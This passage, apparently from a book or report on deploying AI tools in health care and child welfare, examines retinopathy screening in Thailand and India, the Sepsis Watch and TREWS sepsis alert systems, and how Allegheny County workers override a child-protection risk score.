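The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Pupils narrow in a bright room, which makes it harder to get a clear photograph of the retina. The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any below a certain quality. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, between 8% and 39% of photographs in the Thai programme fell below the threshold, so some clinics probably had much more trouble than others.

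The threshold was there for safety, because a dark patch in a photograph can hide signs of disease, and a model that classified the photograph anyway might send home someone who needed treatment. Under the original study protocol, every patient with an ungradable photograph got a referral to an eye doctor. They had to go to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time, money and travel a referral would require of patients.

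The nurses may often have been right about the rejected photographs. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that what a clinician considers gradable can depend on their equipment and experience. A nurse who uses the same camera every day may recognise a smudge it leaves on every photograph. But she can't see what is behind a dark patch any better than the model can, and not all the nurses were good at reading photographs. It made sense to have a specialist check their judgment before relying on it.

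The internet connection caused further delays because the clinics had to upload each photograph for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments when the network failed.

Nurses also hoped the tool would help them get better at reading photographs and convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Another hoped that the tool "could confirm what we already know". Beede reports that the tool could help nurses identify a positive case confidently and refer the patient sooner. But when it rejected a photograph, the original protocol disregarded the nurse's opinion.

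### How one rule changes a clinic's day

Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients in a day, and ten have disease that an eye doctor should see. Twenty patients have an ungradable photograph, including two of the ten with disease. For simplicity, suppose the model makes no mistakes on the photographs it accepts.

| Rule | Referrals | Referred patients with disease | Patients waiting for a specialist to read their photographs |
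|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every patient with an ungradable photograph | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| Have a specialist review ungradable photographs first | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Darken the room, then refer the patients whose photographs are still ungradable | 15 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the clinic refers the eight patients in whom the model finds disease and all 20 with ungradable photographs. Eighteen of them make an unnecessary trip. In the second row, the specialist settles 15 of the 20 cases from the photographs and medical records, finding disease in one, and asks to examine the other five patients. This halves referrals, but a fifth of the patients again have to wait for a specialist's answer. In the third row, a darker room leaves only six patients with ungradable photographs, one of whom has disease.

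Retaking rejected photographs also takes up the nurse's time. If she needs three minutes per patient, photographing the day's 100 patients takes five hours, and one more attempt for each of the 20 whose photographs were rejected adds another hour. With a connection as slow as the one that allowed ten patients in two hours, screening all 100 would take 20 hours.

A rejection rate for photographs can also understate how many patients are affected, because most patients have two eyes photographed. If the model rejects a fifth of photographs and a patient's two photographs are always rejected together, 20 of the 100 patients are affected. If each photograph is rejected independently, 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of patients have at least one rejected photograph, and the first rule would produce about 42 referrals.

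Google switched to the second rule during the study. Eye specialists reviewed the ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records, which Beede says reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. This change didn't require retraining the model, but it used specialists' time, which Thailand was already short of. According to MIT Technology Review, the team was also considering training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect photographs.

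### The trial and the expansion

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the model on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. Patients got the model's result immediately, and a regional retina specialist then read the same photographs as a safety check. The researchers compared both readings with those of a separate panel of specialists. For sight-threatening disease, the model's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity, the share of people without the condition who were not flagged, was about the same, at 95.4% for the model and 95.5% for the specialists.

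The trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Beede says the fieldwork took place alongside a study of the model's performance, which was very likely the same trial or part of it. The trial therefore doesn't show that Google had fixed the problems. The model could be good at detecting disease while the clinics were struggling with rejected photographs and slow uploads.

The trial referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes and referred the same share, it would have about 850,000 referrals a year. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, warned that the specialist care these patients need may not be available. They also called some of the expected benefits, such as more patients following up on referrals, "implied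 but unproven".

The model has performed well since then in southern India. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Sensitivity for the most severe forms of the disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The model rated the few severe cases it misclassified as moderate, so those patients were still referred. Even at these sites, about 13% of the sampled patients had no gradable photograph.

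In October 2024 Google licensed the model to three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra. The companies aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Jackie Wang (2025) writes on Google's Thailand blog that Perceptra's share is about 1 million screenings in Thailand. That is about 100,000 a year in a country that now has about 6 million people with diabetes. In *Google Research at The Check Up*, Hassidim and Chou (2026) report that the model had provided over a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, but they give no separate figure for Thailand.

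### Was it a failure?

The press often presented the Thai deployment as a failure. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* is a typical headline. It fairly describes the first months in some clinics, where patients waited for hours or got referrals they probably did not need, but it is misleading about the model's ability to detect disease, which in the trial was at least as good as the specialists'.

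Google also discovered the problems in a supervised study, changed the referral rule and published the results, which is roughly the purpose of a pilot, though it could have found some of the problems sooner. Nurses who knew what their rooms and internet connections were like had no way of knowing which photographs the model would reject, and the developers, who knew the quality threshold, didn't know about the rooms. A nurse could have worked in a bright room for years without any reason to report it, because the eye doctors could still read many of her photographs.

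Calling the deployment a success would also be too strong, because the published results do not show that fewer people in Thailand have gone blind, and most of the evidence comes from Google or its partners. Some independent evidence suggests that on-the-spot results help. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial of AI screening for young people with diabetes in which everyone offered the AI test completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. An examination is easier to complete during a visit the patient is already making, but patients found to have the disease still need treatment.

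### A looser threshold in northern India

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, compared three commercial systems on 250 people around Chandigarh before choosing one for a public clinic. One system flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, although human graders found disease in only 133. In a London comparison cited by Retinal Physician, eight systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of screenings without visible disease.

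The best of the three Indian systems had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. After its maker trained it further, an optometrist used it on 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab in 2022. Duggal and colleagues report that sensitivity rose to 99.6% and specificity fell to 64.7%. These figures are almost certainly swapped. The graders found disease in 189 eyes and the system flagged only 124, so it cannot have caught nearly all the diseased eyes. With the figures swapped, it would have caught about 122 and raised two false alarms, for a total of 124.

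Accuracy therefore changed little between the two stages, but the system missed about a third of the diseased eyes in both. Another model had reached a sensitivity of 89% at two Indian eye hospitals. The system in Punjab caught 79% of cases serious enough for a referral, but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina.

The quality threshold caused the opposite problem to the one in Thailand. The graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the system rejected only four. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, and the system accepted all 21. A cataract is itself a reason to see an eye doctor, so if the system had rejected these patients' photographs, the Thai rule of referring everyone with an ungradable photograph would have helped them.

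A strict threshold for image quality leads to unnecessary trips for healthy people, while a loose one can result in people being told their eyes are fine based on an unreadable photograph. Some systems judge close to the same share of images ungradable as human graders do. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence based diabetic retinopathy* found that, in Australian clinics, the AI system called 13.4% of images ungradable and the graders 15.6%.

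In Punjab, poor lighting and power problems had made 26% of photographs ungradable. The team sealed the windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen, and improved the seating and equipment. These changes, none of which involved the model, raised the share of gradable photographs to 95.6%. The team made them together, so it is unclear how much the darkness alone contributed.

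Many patients did not follow up on their referrals. Of the 64 people referred, the team reached 28 by phone a month later, and only nine of them had sought the recommended care. Eleven of the other 19 said it was harvest season. Five of the nine who sought care went to places with no eye care services.

### A site checklist

These cases suggest some questions to answer before a launch. Staff could answer several of them in a single visit, if asked, from knowledge that nobody has written down. Others take longer, either because staff need to trust the person asking or because nobody knows the answer yet.

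| Question | Why it matters | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff darken the room, and is there time for pupils to widen? | Poor lighting made photographs ungradable in both countries | One visit |
| How long does an upload take at the busiest hour, and what happens when the power or network fails? | One Thai clinic screened ten patients in two hours | One visit, on a busy morning |
| Where do referred patients go, what does the trip cost them, and can they get treatment there? | Five patients in Punjab went to places without eye care | One visit, then a call to each destination |
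| When in the year are patients unable to travel? | Harvest was the main reason for missing a referral | One conversation |
| Which of the site's photographs does the system reject, and which does it wrongly accept? | The Thai threshold rejected many photographs, while the one in Punjab let nearly everything through | A silent trial that includes the bad photographs |
| How well does each nurse read photographs? | The nurse's opinion could help decide what to do with a rejected one | Several weeks of comparing her readings with a specialist's |
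| Do staff have reasons to steer patients away from the system? | Some Thai nurses discouraged patients from taking part | Repeated visits |
| Do referred patients get treatment? | Only nine of 64 in Punjab were known to have sought care | Follow-up over several months |

Even the quick items depend on asking the right person. A community health worker in Punjab could probably have named the harvest weeks immediately, but an engineer who asked her only about the camera and the internet connection would not have heard about them. The nurses who discouraged patients had less reason to mention it, since they were undermining a study the visitors had come to run.

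## Placing the output in a team's daily work

In the Thai clinics, the nurse who took the photograph also received the result. In a hospital, many people could receive a risk score, so the project team has to decide who gets it, when, through which channel, and what that person should do in response.

Duke University Hospital's first attempt, before Sepsis Watch, used a simpler score to warn staff about patients who were getting worse, with a pop-up in the electronic record. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, report that the pop-up could appear more than 100 times a day for a single high-risk patient and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, gives a lower figure, reporting that nurses dismissed 63.4% of the alerts. Patient outcomes did not improve.

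### How clinicians shaped Sepsis Watch

Front-line clinicians proposed the new project in 2015. They thought most failures in sepsis care came after someone had recognised the illness, and one doctor urged the team to "think beyond detection". SEP-1, the US quality measure for sepsis, requires staff to complete a "bundle" of tests and treatments, including blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, some within three hours and the rest within six. Duke's patients often got some of these but missed the later ones. The team therefore built an app that predicts sepsis and tracks which steps each patient still needs. Elish writes that the team's stated goal was to manage sepsis better, not necessarily to reduce deaths.

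Label leakage is less of a problem for this aim than it was for the first Epic model. Sepsis Watch also uses antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, but it can still help a doctor who already suspects sepsis, because that doctor may forget a follow-up test a few hours later.

Clinicians chose the data the model would use and reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold. Two nurses commented on successive versions of the screen. In the first version, the app could hide a patient for 12 hours. The second removed this feature so that every patient stayed visible. The team also avoided the phrase "code sepsis", because a "code" brings in a specialised team, whereas here the emergency staff would still do all the treating.

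### Why nurses from another unit got the alerts

Hao (2023) explains in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that emergency doctors decide whether to treat a patient for sepsis, but they had no time to watch another app. The team therefore gave the app to the rapid response nurses, intensive care nurses who help with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. One nurse per shift carried the tablet in addition to her other duties.

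According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk. This left about 21 patients to discuss each day, or 10 to 11 per twelve-hour shift.

The nurse had to phone the emergency doctor about each of these patients. She could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment herself, and a patient went onto the treatment list only if the doctor agreed. At the threshold the team chose, about one high-risk alert in five was correct, so most calls about high-risk patients concerned someone who would not develop sepsis.

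A stricter duty to respond to alerts can be dangerous. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with very low blood pressure and set off a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might collect in her lungs. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Under Duke's rules, the alert would have led to a phone call, and the doctor would have decided whether to give fluids.

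How closely the recipient already watches the patient also matters. UC Davis Health gave patients in its bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. A nurse there told Scientific American that nurses were already catching problems much faster in the sickest patients. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. An emergency department may benefit more, because one doctor there looks after many patients who have just arrived.

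### Phoning the emergency doctors

The rapid response nurses had barely dealt with emergency doctors before the project. In the four weeks leading up to the launch in November 2018, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two groups. Clinicians did this work, while the statisticians and developers largely stayed away from front-line staff. The emergency department's medical director told the doctors to expect calls, but many were still unaware of the system in the first few weeks after the launch.

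Some doctors reacted to the calls with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, told WIRED that doctors asked her why the system had flagged a patient, and that she had no good answer because the model's output did not include reasons (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). She and her colleagues began to read the patient's chart before each call so they could give the doctor clinical reasons for concern as well as a score. They also learned to avoid certain times of day and to gauge a doctor's mood before raising an alert.

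None of this was in the original design, though nurses and doctors had worked on it for two years. The team also noticed that messages were getting stuck. When a patient needed antibiotics that a doctor had already ordered, the rapid response nurse would call the charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team then had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. Staff could hardly have described these habits in an interview before launch, because nobody had yet had to make the calls.

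The nurses' tact may have caused delays. Hao reports that the nurses decided to make only one call a day, covering several high-risk patients, when the doctors were least busy. But half of the patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department met the criteria within about two hours of arriving, so a daily call would have come too late for many of them. It is unclear how strictly the nurses kept to this arrangement or how long patients waited.

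### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, studied the project for two years and wrote a report on it with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. They call what the nurses did "repair work". According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the report, a new AI system breaks some of the working relationships and routines around it, and somebody has to mend them before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this work, drawing on what Data & Society describes as knowledge of schedules, doctors' moods and clinical care.

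Sepsis Watch upset the usual hierarchy of doctors and nurses. Doctors normally assess patients and tell nurses what to do, but now nurses from another part of the hospital were phoning the emergency department's (ED) senior doctors, called attendings, to suggest that their patients might have sepsis. One nurse remembered thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?", according to Hao. Royer (2020) notes in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the report, that the calls were even harder because the nurse had usually not seen the patient. The head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

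The calls also revealed a disagreement about priorities. Hospital managers saw the emergency department as the place to catch sepsis, while many of its doctors did not consider sepsis a pressing problem there and thought the tool interfered with their judgment. Their view is understandable, since about one in 29 adult patients (1,377 of 39,918) developed sepsis in the department in the six months before launch, and a doctor dealing with broken bones and psychiatric emergencies does not see the hospital's totals. Yet before launch, an emergency doctor had told Elish that "sepsis is always on the front burner". Perhaps the doctors who talked to the project team early on were more interested in sepsis than their colleagues.

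Staff had no explanation of the scores, so they made up their own. One nurse wrongly thought the system searched the record for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told WIRED that such findings were more concerning than he had expected, and his team changed its training and documentation. Sendak and colleagues say that staff may have trusted the model too much at first but adjusted as they used it.

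### Did patients benefit?

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch, reports large gains. Its account of the launch, *Sepsis Watch*, says the hospital completed the three-hour bundle twice as often during the six-month pilot as in the two years before. The institute's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) says that since 2018 bundle completion has risen by 89% and the ratio of actual deaths to those expected for such patients has fallen by 27%.

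It is unclear how much of these gains came from Sepsis Watch. The institute compares results before and after the launch without describing a control group. The hospital also trained nurses in sepsis care and began discussing individual cases at monthly meetings, which could have improved treatment without any model. The baseline is uncertain too. The implementation study found that before launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Completion cannot have doubled from 51%, so the doubling must refer to a different measure, set by the US agency Medicare, that covers more steps than these three.

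Completing more bundles may not save lives either. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* describes a systematic review that found no evidence that compliance with SEP-1 lowers mortality. A month later, CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reported on a second study. The fall in deaths is therefore the more important figure, and the one that most needs a comparison group.

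Elish and Watkins also wonder whether the improvement came from the model or from the nurses, whose calls kept reminding doctors about sepsis. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same calls about patients chosen by a simple rule. If care improved just as much, the hospital would not need the deep learning model.

The Duke team considered a randomised trial at the one hospital but decided against it. Expert clinicians can find it hard to do a task both with and without computer support, and the few nurses trained on the app might have carried their new habits to the comparison patients. The team suggested that a later trial randomise whole hospitals.

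### Moving to other hospitals

In June 2019, Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals, Duke Raleigh and Duke Regional, and tailored the workflow to each. Duke Regional got a second version in June 2024. In its first 60 days, that version sent staff 614 pages about 436 patient visits, or about ten pages a day.

Elish told Hao that "you can't just develop one thing in one place" and then use it elsewhere. The model itself is at least a partial exception, since Valan and colleagues found that it did well on past records from Summa Health in Ohio. But their test didn't involve nurses phoning doctors. A new hospital may be able to use the model unchanged and still have to work out for itself who calls whom.

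### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, instead sends its alerts to the doctors and nurses already treating the patient.

| | Duke's earlier warning score | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Nurses caring for the patient | A rapid response nurse from another unit | Doctors and nurses treating the patient |
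| When | Repeatedly, sometimes over 100 times a day | When a patient meets the sepsis criteria or is at high risk | After a sign of organ dysfunction appears |
| Channel | Pop-up in the record | Tablet app, then a phone call | Flag in the corner of the record |
| Expected response | Act on the pop-up or cancel it | Phone the emergency doctor, who decides | A doctor or other prescriber confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it |

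The flag does not block the screen, so staff can keep working and return to it later. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians described it as a "second pair of eyes", and some used it to decide whom to see next. Few understood how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked vital signs against fixed limits, but this did not put them off. They came to trust it by watching what it did with different patients and by hearing from colleagues who used it. They still relied on what they saw at the bedside; one emergency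 doctor said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see."

The developers had delayed the alerts until a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted something they could check for themselves. The delay probably made the alerts easier to accept, but it gives up some of the early warning a prediction could offer. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

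Some clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients and just follow the tool's output. The interviews may give too favourable a picture, since they cover only clinicians who agreed to take part, at a hospital where most staff already used the system.

### The 2022 outcome study

Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that the TREWS study covered more than 760,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, over 17,000 of which involved sepsis. Adams and colleagues, who published the mortality results in 2022, compared patients who had all received an alert, not care with and without TREWS as the headline suggests. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three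 hours had about an 18% lower risk of dying in hospital than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

Nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or a slow response, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, well-staffed wards might both answer alerts faster and lose fewer patients, even if the faster response made no difference.

| | Patients with sepsis | Share who die | Prompt responses | Deaths after a prompt response | Deaths after a late or no response |
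|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 1,000 | 12% | 800 | 96 | 24 |
| Short-staffed wards | 1,000 | 20% | 300 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 2,000 | 16% | 1,100 | 156 | 164 |

Among patients with a prompt response, 156 of 1,100 die, or 14.2%. Among the others, 164 of 900 die, or 18.2%. A prompt response appears to cut the risk of death by 22%, although in this example it has no effect on it.

Statistical adjustment can correct for staffing or severity only as far as the records capture them. A nurse who answers an alert at once because the patient's skin looks wrong is using information the researchers don't have. If staff respond fastest to the patients most likely to die, the benefit could look too small. But sepsis that is easy to recognise may also be easier to treat, which could make the benefit look too large.

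Sendak, who works on the rival system at Duke, praised the study but called for standardised trials with outside partners who have no stake in the results. Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS, also founded a company that develops it. The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a similar system in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but that is a much smaller claim than an 18% cut in deaths.

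### Does co-design explain the difference?

Mirugwe argues that involving clinicians throughout the design of TREWS appears to be a major reason why it did better than the first Epic Sepsis Model. He acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, prediction target, setting and institutional support. As evidence, he cites the TREWS outcome study and a paper by Sendak and colleagues, which is about a different system, Duke's Sepsis Watch. The interviews at Johns Hopkins are better support, since they document changes that clinicians asked for.

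Co-design can't easily explain the gap in accuracy. Epic's first model did badly in Michigan even on past records, where it made no difference who received the alerts. Clinicians could have helped Epic choose a better label, but that is different from helping to fit alerts into a shift.

More plausibly, co-design made staff more willing to respond. They evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, while Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's. But people also stop answering alerts that are usually wrong, so accuracy probably explains some of the difference.

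The two children's emergency departments provide better evidence that workflow matters. Their alerts prompted team meetings, and treatment became faster even though the model's accuracy was disappointing. Duke tried two systems in the same hospital, but the model and the workflow changed together. To separate their effects, a hospital could keep one model and randomly assign some wards to pop-ups and others to calls from a nurse.

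### Who does the extra work

One objection to systems like Sepsis Watch, even successful ones, is that the hospital gets credit for an innovation while nurses do the repair work needed to make it function, on top of a full shift. The rapid response nurses were on the payroll, but they had to fit the calls in around their other patients. Data & Society argues that people in AI value the work of starting and building a system, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", and overlook the daily work of running it.

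Nurses elsewhere have similar complaints. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Bedside staff had to check every one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.

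One option is to provide staff for the work. Duke created a full-time post for someone to work with front-line staff and the departments involved. This helped with training and coordination, but the nurse with the tablet still had to make the calls. A hospital that expects 21 calls a day could give the nurse fewer other duties or pay for another nurse.

Another option is to name the work, so that it appears in job descriptions and counts towards promotion. Four nurses co-authored Duke's implementation study, and Sendak and colleagues credit the rapid response nurses with developing a new skill, assessing sepsis from records without seeing the patient. Royer adds that hospitals should pay for such expertise. Recognition without pay or time would not reduce the nurses' workload.

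Hospitals can also count the work as part of the staff time a system requires. Duke estimated that its staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not including students and trainees. If reading the chart and phoning the doctor took ten minutes per patient, 21 patients a day would take three and a half hours, or about 1,280 hours a year. At that rate, this work would take as many hours as the project in a little over six years. A hospital that finds this too much can raise the alert threshold, or let the nurse skip the call when the doctor has already ordered every item in the bundle.

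## When practitioners overrule the system: child protection

At Duke, a sepsis alert led to treatment only if the emergency doctor agreed. Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have slightly less freedom. They use a computer score to help decide whether to investigate a family, and they need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the score is among the highest. The county has let outside researchers study these decisions for years, so the evidence on what happens when practitioners override a system is unusually good.

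### From a phone call to a score

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county handles a report. A teacher, relative, doctor or police officer calls a hotline. If the caller alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. The county can choose whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of those studied. A call screener notes the allegation, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the home. A supervisor makes the final decision. The county screens in 44% of these discretionary reports.

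County records hold hundreds of items per family, and screeners once had little guidance on how to weigh them. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed them into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The tool uses earlier reports, court and jail records and other county data about everyone involved, but does not use race.

The first version made two predictions for each child: whether the child would be reported again within two years if the county screened the family out, and whether the child would be removed from home within two years if the county screened the family in. The screener saw the highest of the children's scores. If a girl scored 1 for a new report and 15 for removal, and her brother scored 10 and 3, the screener would see 15. A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" notice, which a supervisor could override by documenting the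 reasons.

In late 2018 Allegheny County dropped the prediction of new reports from its tool, which now predicts only a child's removal from home. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

### Removal in two years and safety tonight

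For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. The workers distinguished long-term risk from immediate safety. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was using drugs. One said the chance of removal within two years had "very little to do with immediate safety".

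A child's score can be too low or too high for the danger the child is in now. A child with no history in the county's records may be in immediate danger and still get a low score. A teenager with a long record may get a 20 when the new report describes nothing that needs a visit. Removal is also an imperfect sign of harm. Workers said that some children enter foster care after a conflict with their parents, without any abuse, while many children in danger stay at home. Removal also follows from the agency's own involvement, so an investigation makes it more likely.

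The developers knew about much of this, and the mismatch was largely a deliberate compromise. They wanted workers to consider long-term risk as well as immediate safety, and removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. The mismatch does little harm if workers treat the score as one more piece of information, but it is a good reason not to base the decision on the score alone.

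### A fault that showed the wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, some families got the wrong score because some live database queries returned zero in error. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Introducing such errors deliberately, as an experiment, would have been unethical.

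Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of all reports both before and after the launch, but among reports that qualified for the mandatory notice, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. They also overruled the tool, screening in only 66% of the reports that displayed the notice and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then opened cases for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

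These overrides may not have required tacit knowledge. A "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from correct inputs, and workers could look up most of those inputs in the county's database, so they may simply have read the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to read such files before the tool existed. The study is strong evidence for keeping the original records available to staff, but weaker evidence that staff know things that aren't in any record.

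### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county has always said that workers make the decision, so this policy is hypothetical.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
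| Workers before the tool (2015–16) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool (2016–18) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (2016–18, hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Of all the Black children reported, workers screened out 22.3% whom the tool would have screened in, and screened in 13.1% whom it would have screened out. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and about 19.5%. The paper prints the last figure as 29.5%, which does not fit its totals. Several workers said they ignored race. Five said they allowed for bias in who gets reported, and one gave the example of a dentist who had not reported the family of a white teenager who needed nine root canals.

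A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because if poverty puts more of the county's Black children in danger, equal rates would leave some of them without help. The tool alone would also have been more accurate by its own standard, with 51.0% of its decisions matching what happened later, compared with 46.5% of the workers' decisions. But this standard counted removals and new reports, which workers were not trying to predict. Nobody has compared how well the tool and the workers judge whether a child is safe now, which is the question workers ask.

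### What workers knew that the tool did not

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits to describe the knowledge behind the overrides. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, workers screened in a family with a low score because of what the caller said about a visiting relative. Some families had high scores after repeated reports that workers attributed to separated parents retaliating against each other. Cheng and colleagues describe a child with a score of 20 who was already in custody, so a visit to the home would have achieved little.

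Most of this knowledge is missing from the model's data. The screener could explain it in a sentence, and had often heard it from the caller only minutes before. Since 2018 screeners have been able to enter a type of allegation, such as "Parent/Child Conflict", but that category covers everything from shouting matches to much more serious incidents. One screener wanted to remove a factor and see how the score changed.

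How workers judge a caller's motives is harder to put into words, and the judgment is easier to get wrong. A mother in a custody dispute has a reason to exaggerate, but she may be the first to notice that her child is being hurt. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow up the children, so their examples show what workers relied on but not how often the workers were right.

The workers also knew little about the tool, because the county deliberately told them little about its inputs in case they might enter data to get the score they wanted. They tried to work out how it behaved by trial and error, sometimes betting on what a score would be. Many thought that the tool penalised families for using public services. The county replied that, for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. A worker who overrides a score because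 of a wrong guess about how the tool works is not contributing expert knowledge, and the county could reduce such errors by explaining the inputs.

### The case for the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the best evidence that the tool improved on workers' unaided judgment. They studied 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool's launch, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with the same score and similar circumstances, it narrowed by 3.1 points, about half its original size.

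The gap shrank most at scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65%. For most of these reports, workers need a supervisor's approval to screen a family out, so the tool seems to have reduced disparities most where workers had the least discretion. Differences between individual screeners also shrank, mainly because fewer of them had very large racial gaps.

The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by 1.7 percentage points, or nearly half, although the investigators who recommend removals do not see the score. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Workers also became less likely to make the most worrying mistake, screening out a child who then entered foster care within six months. The share of reports with this mistake fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children.

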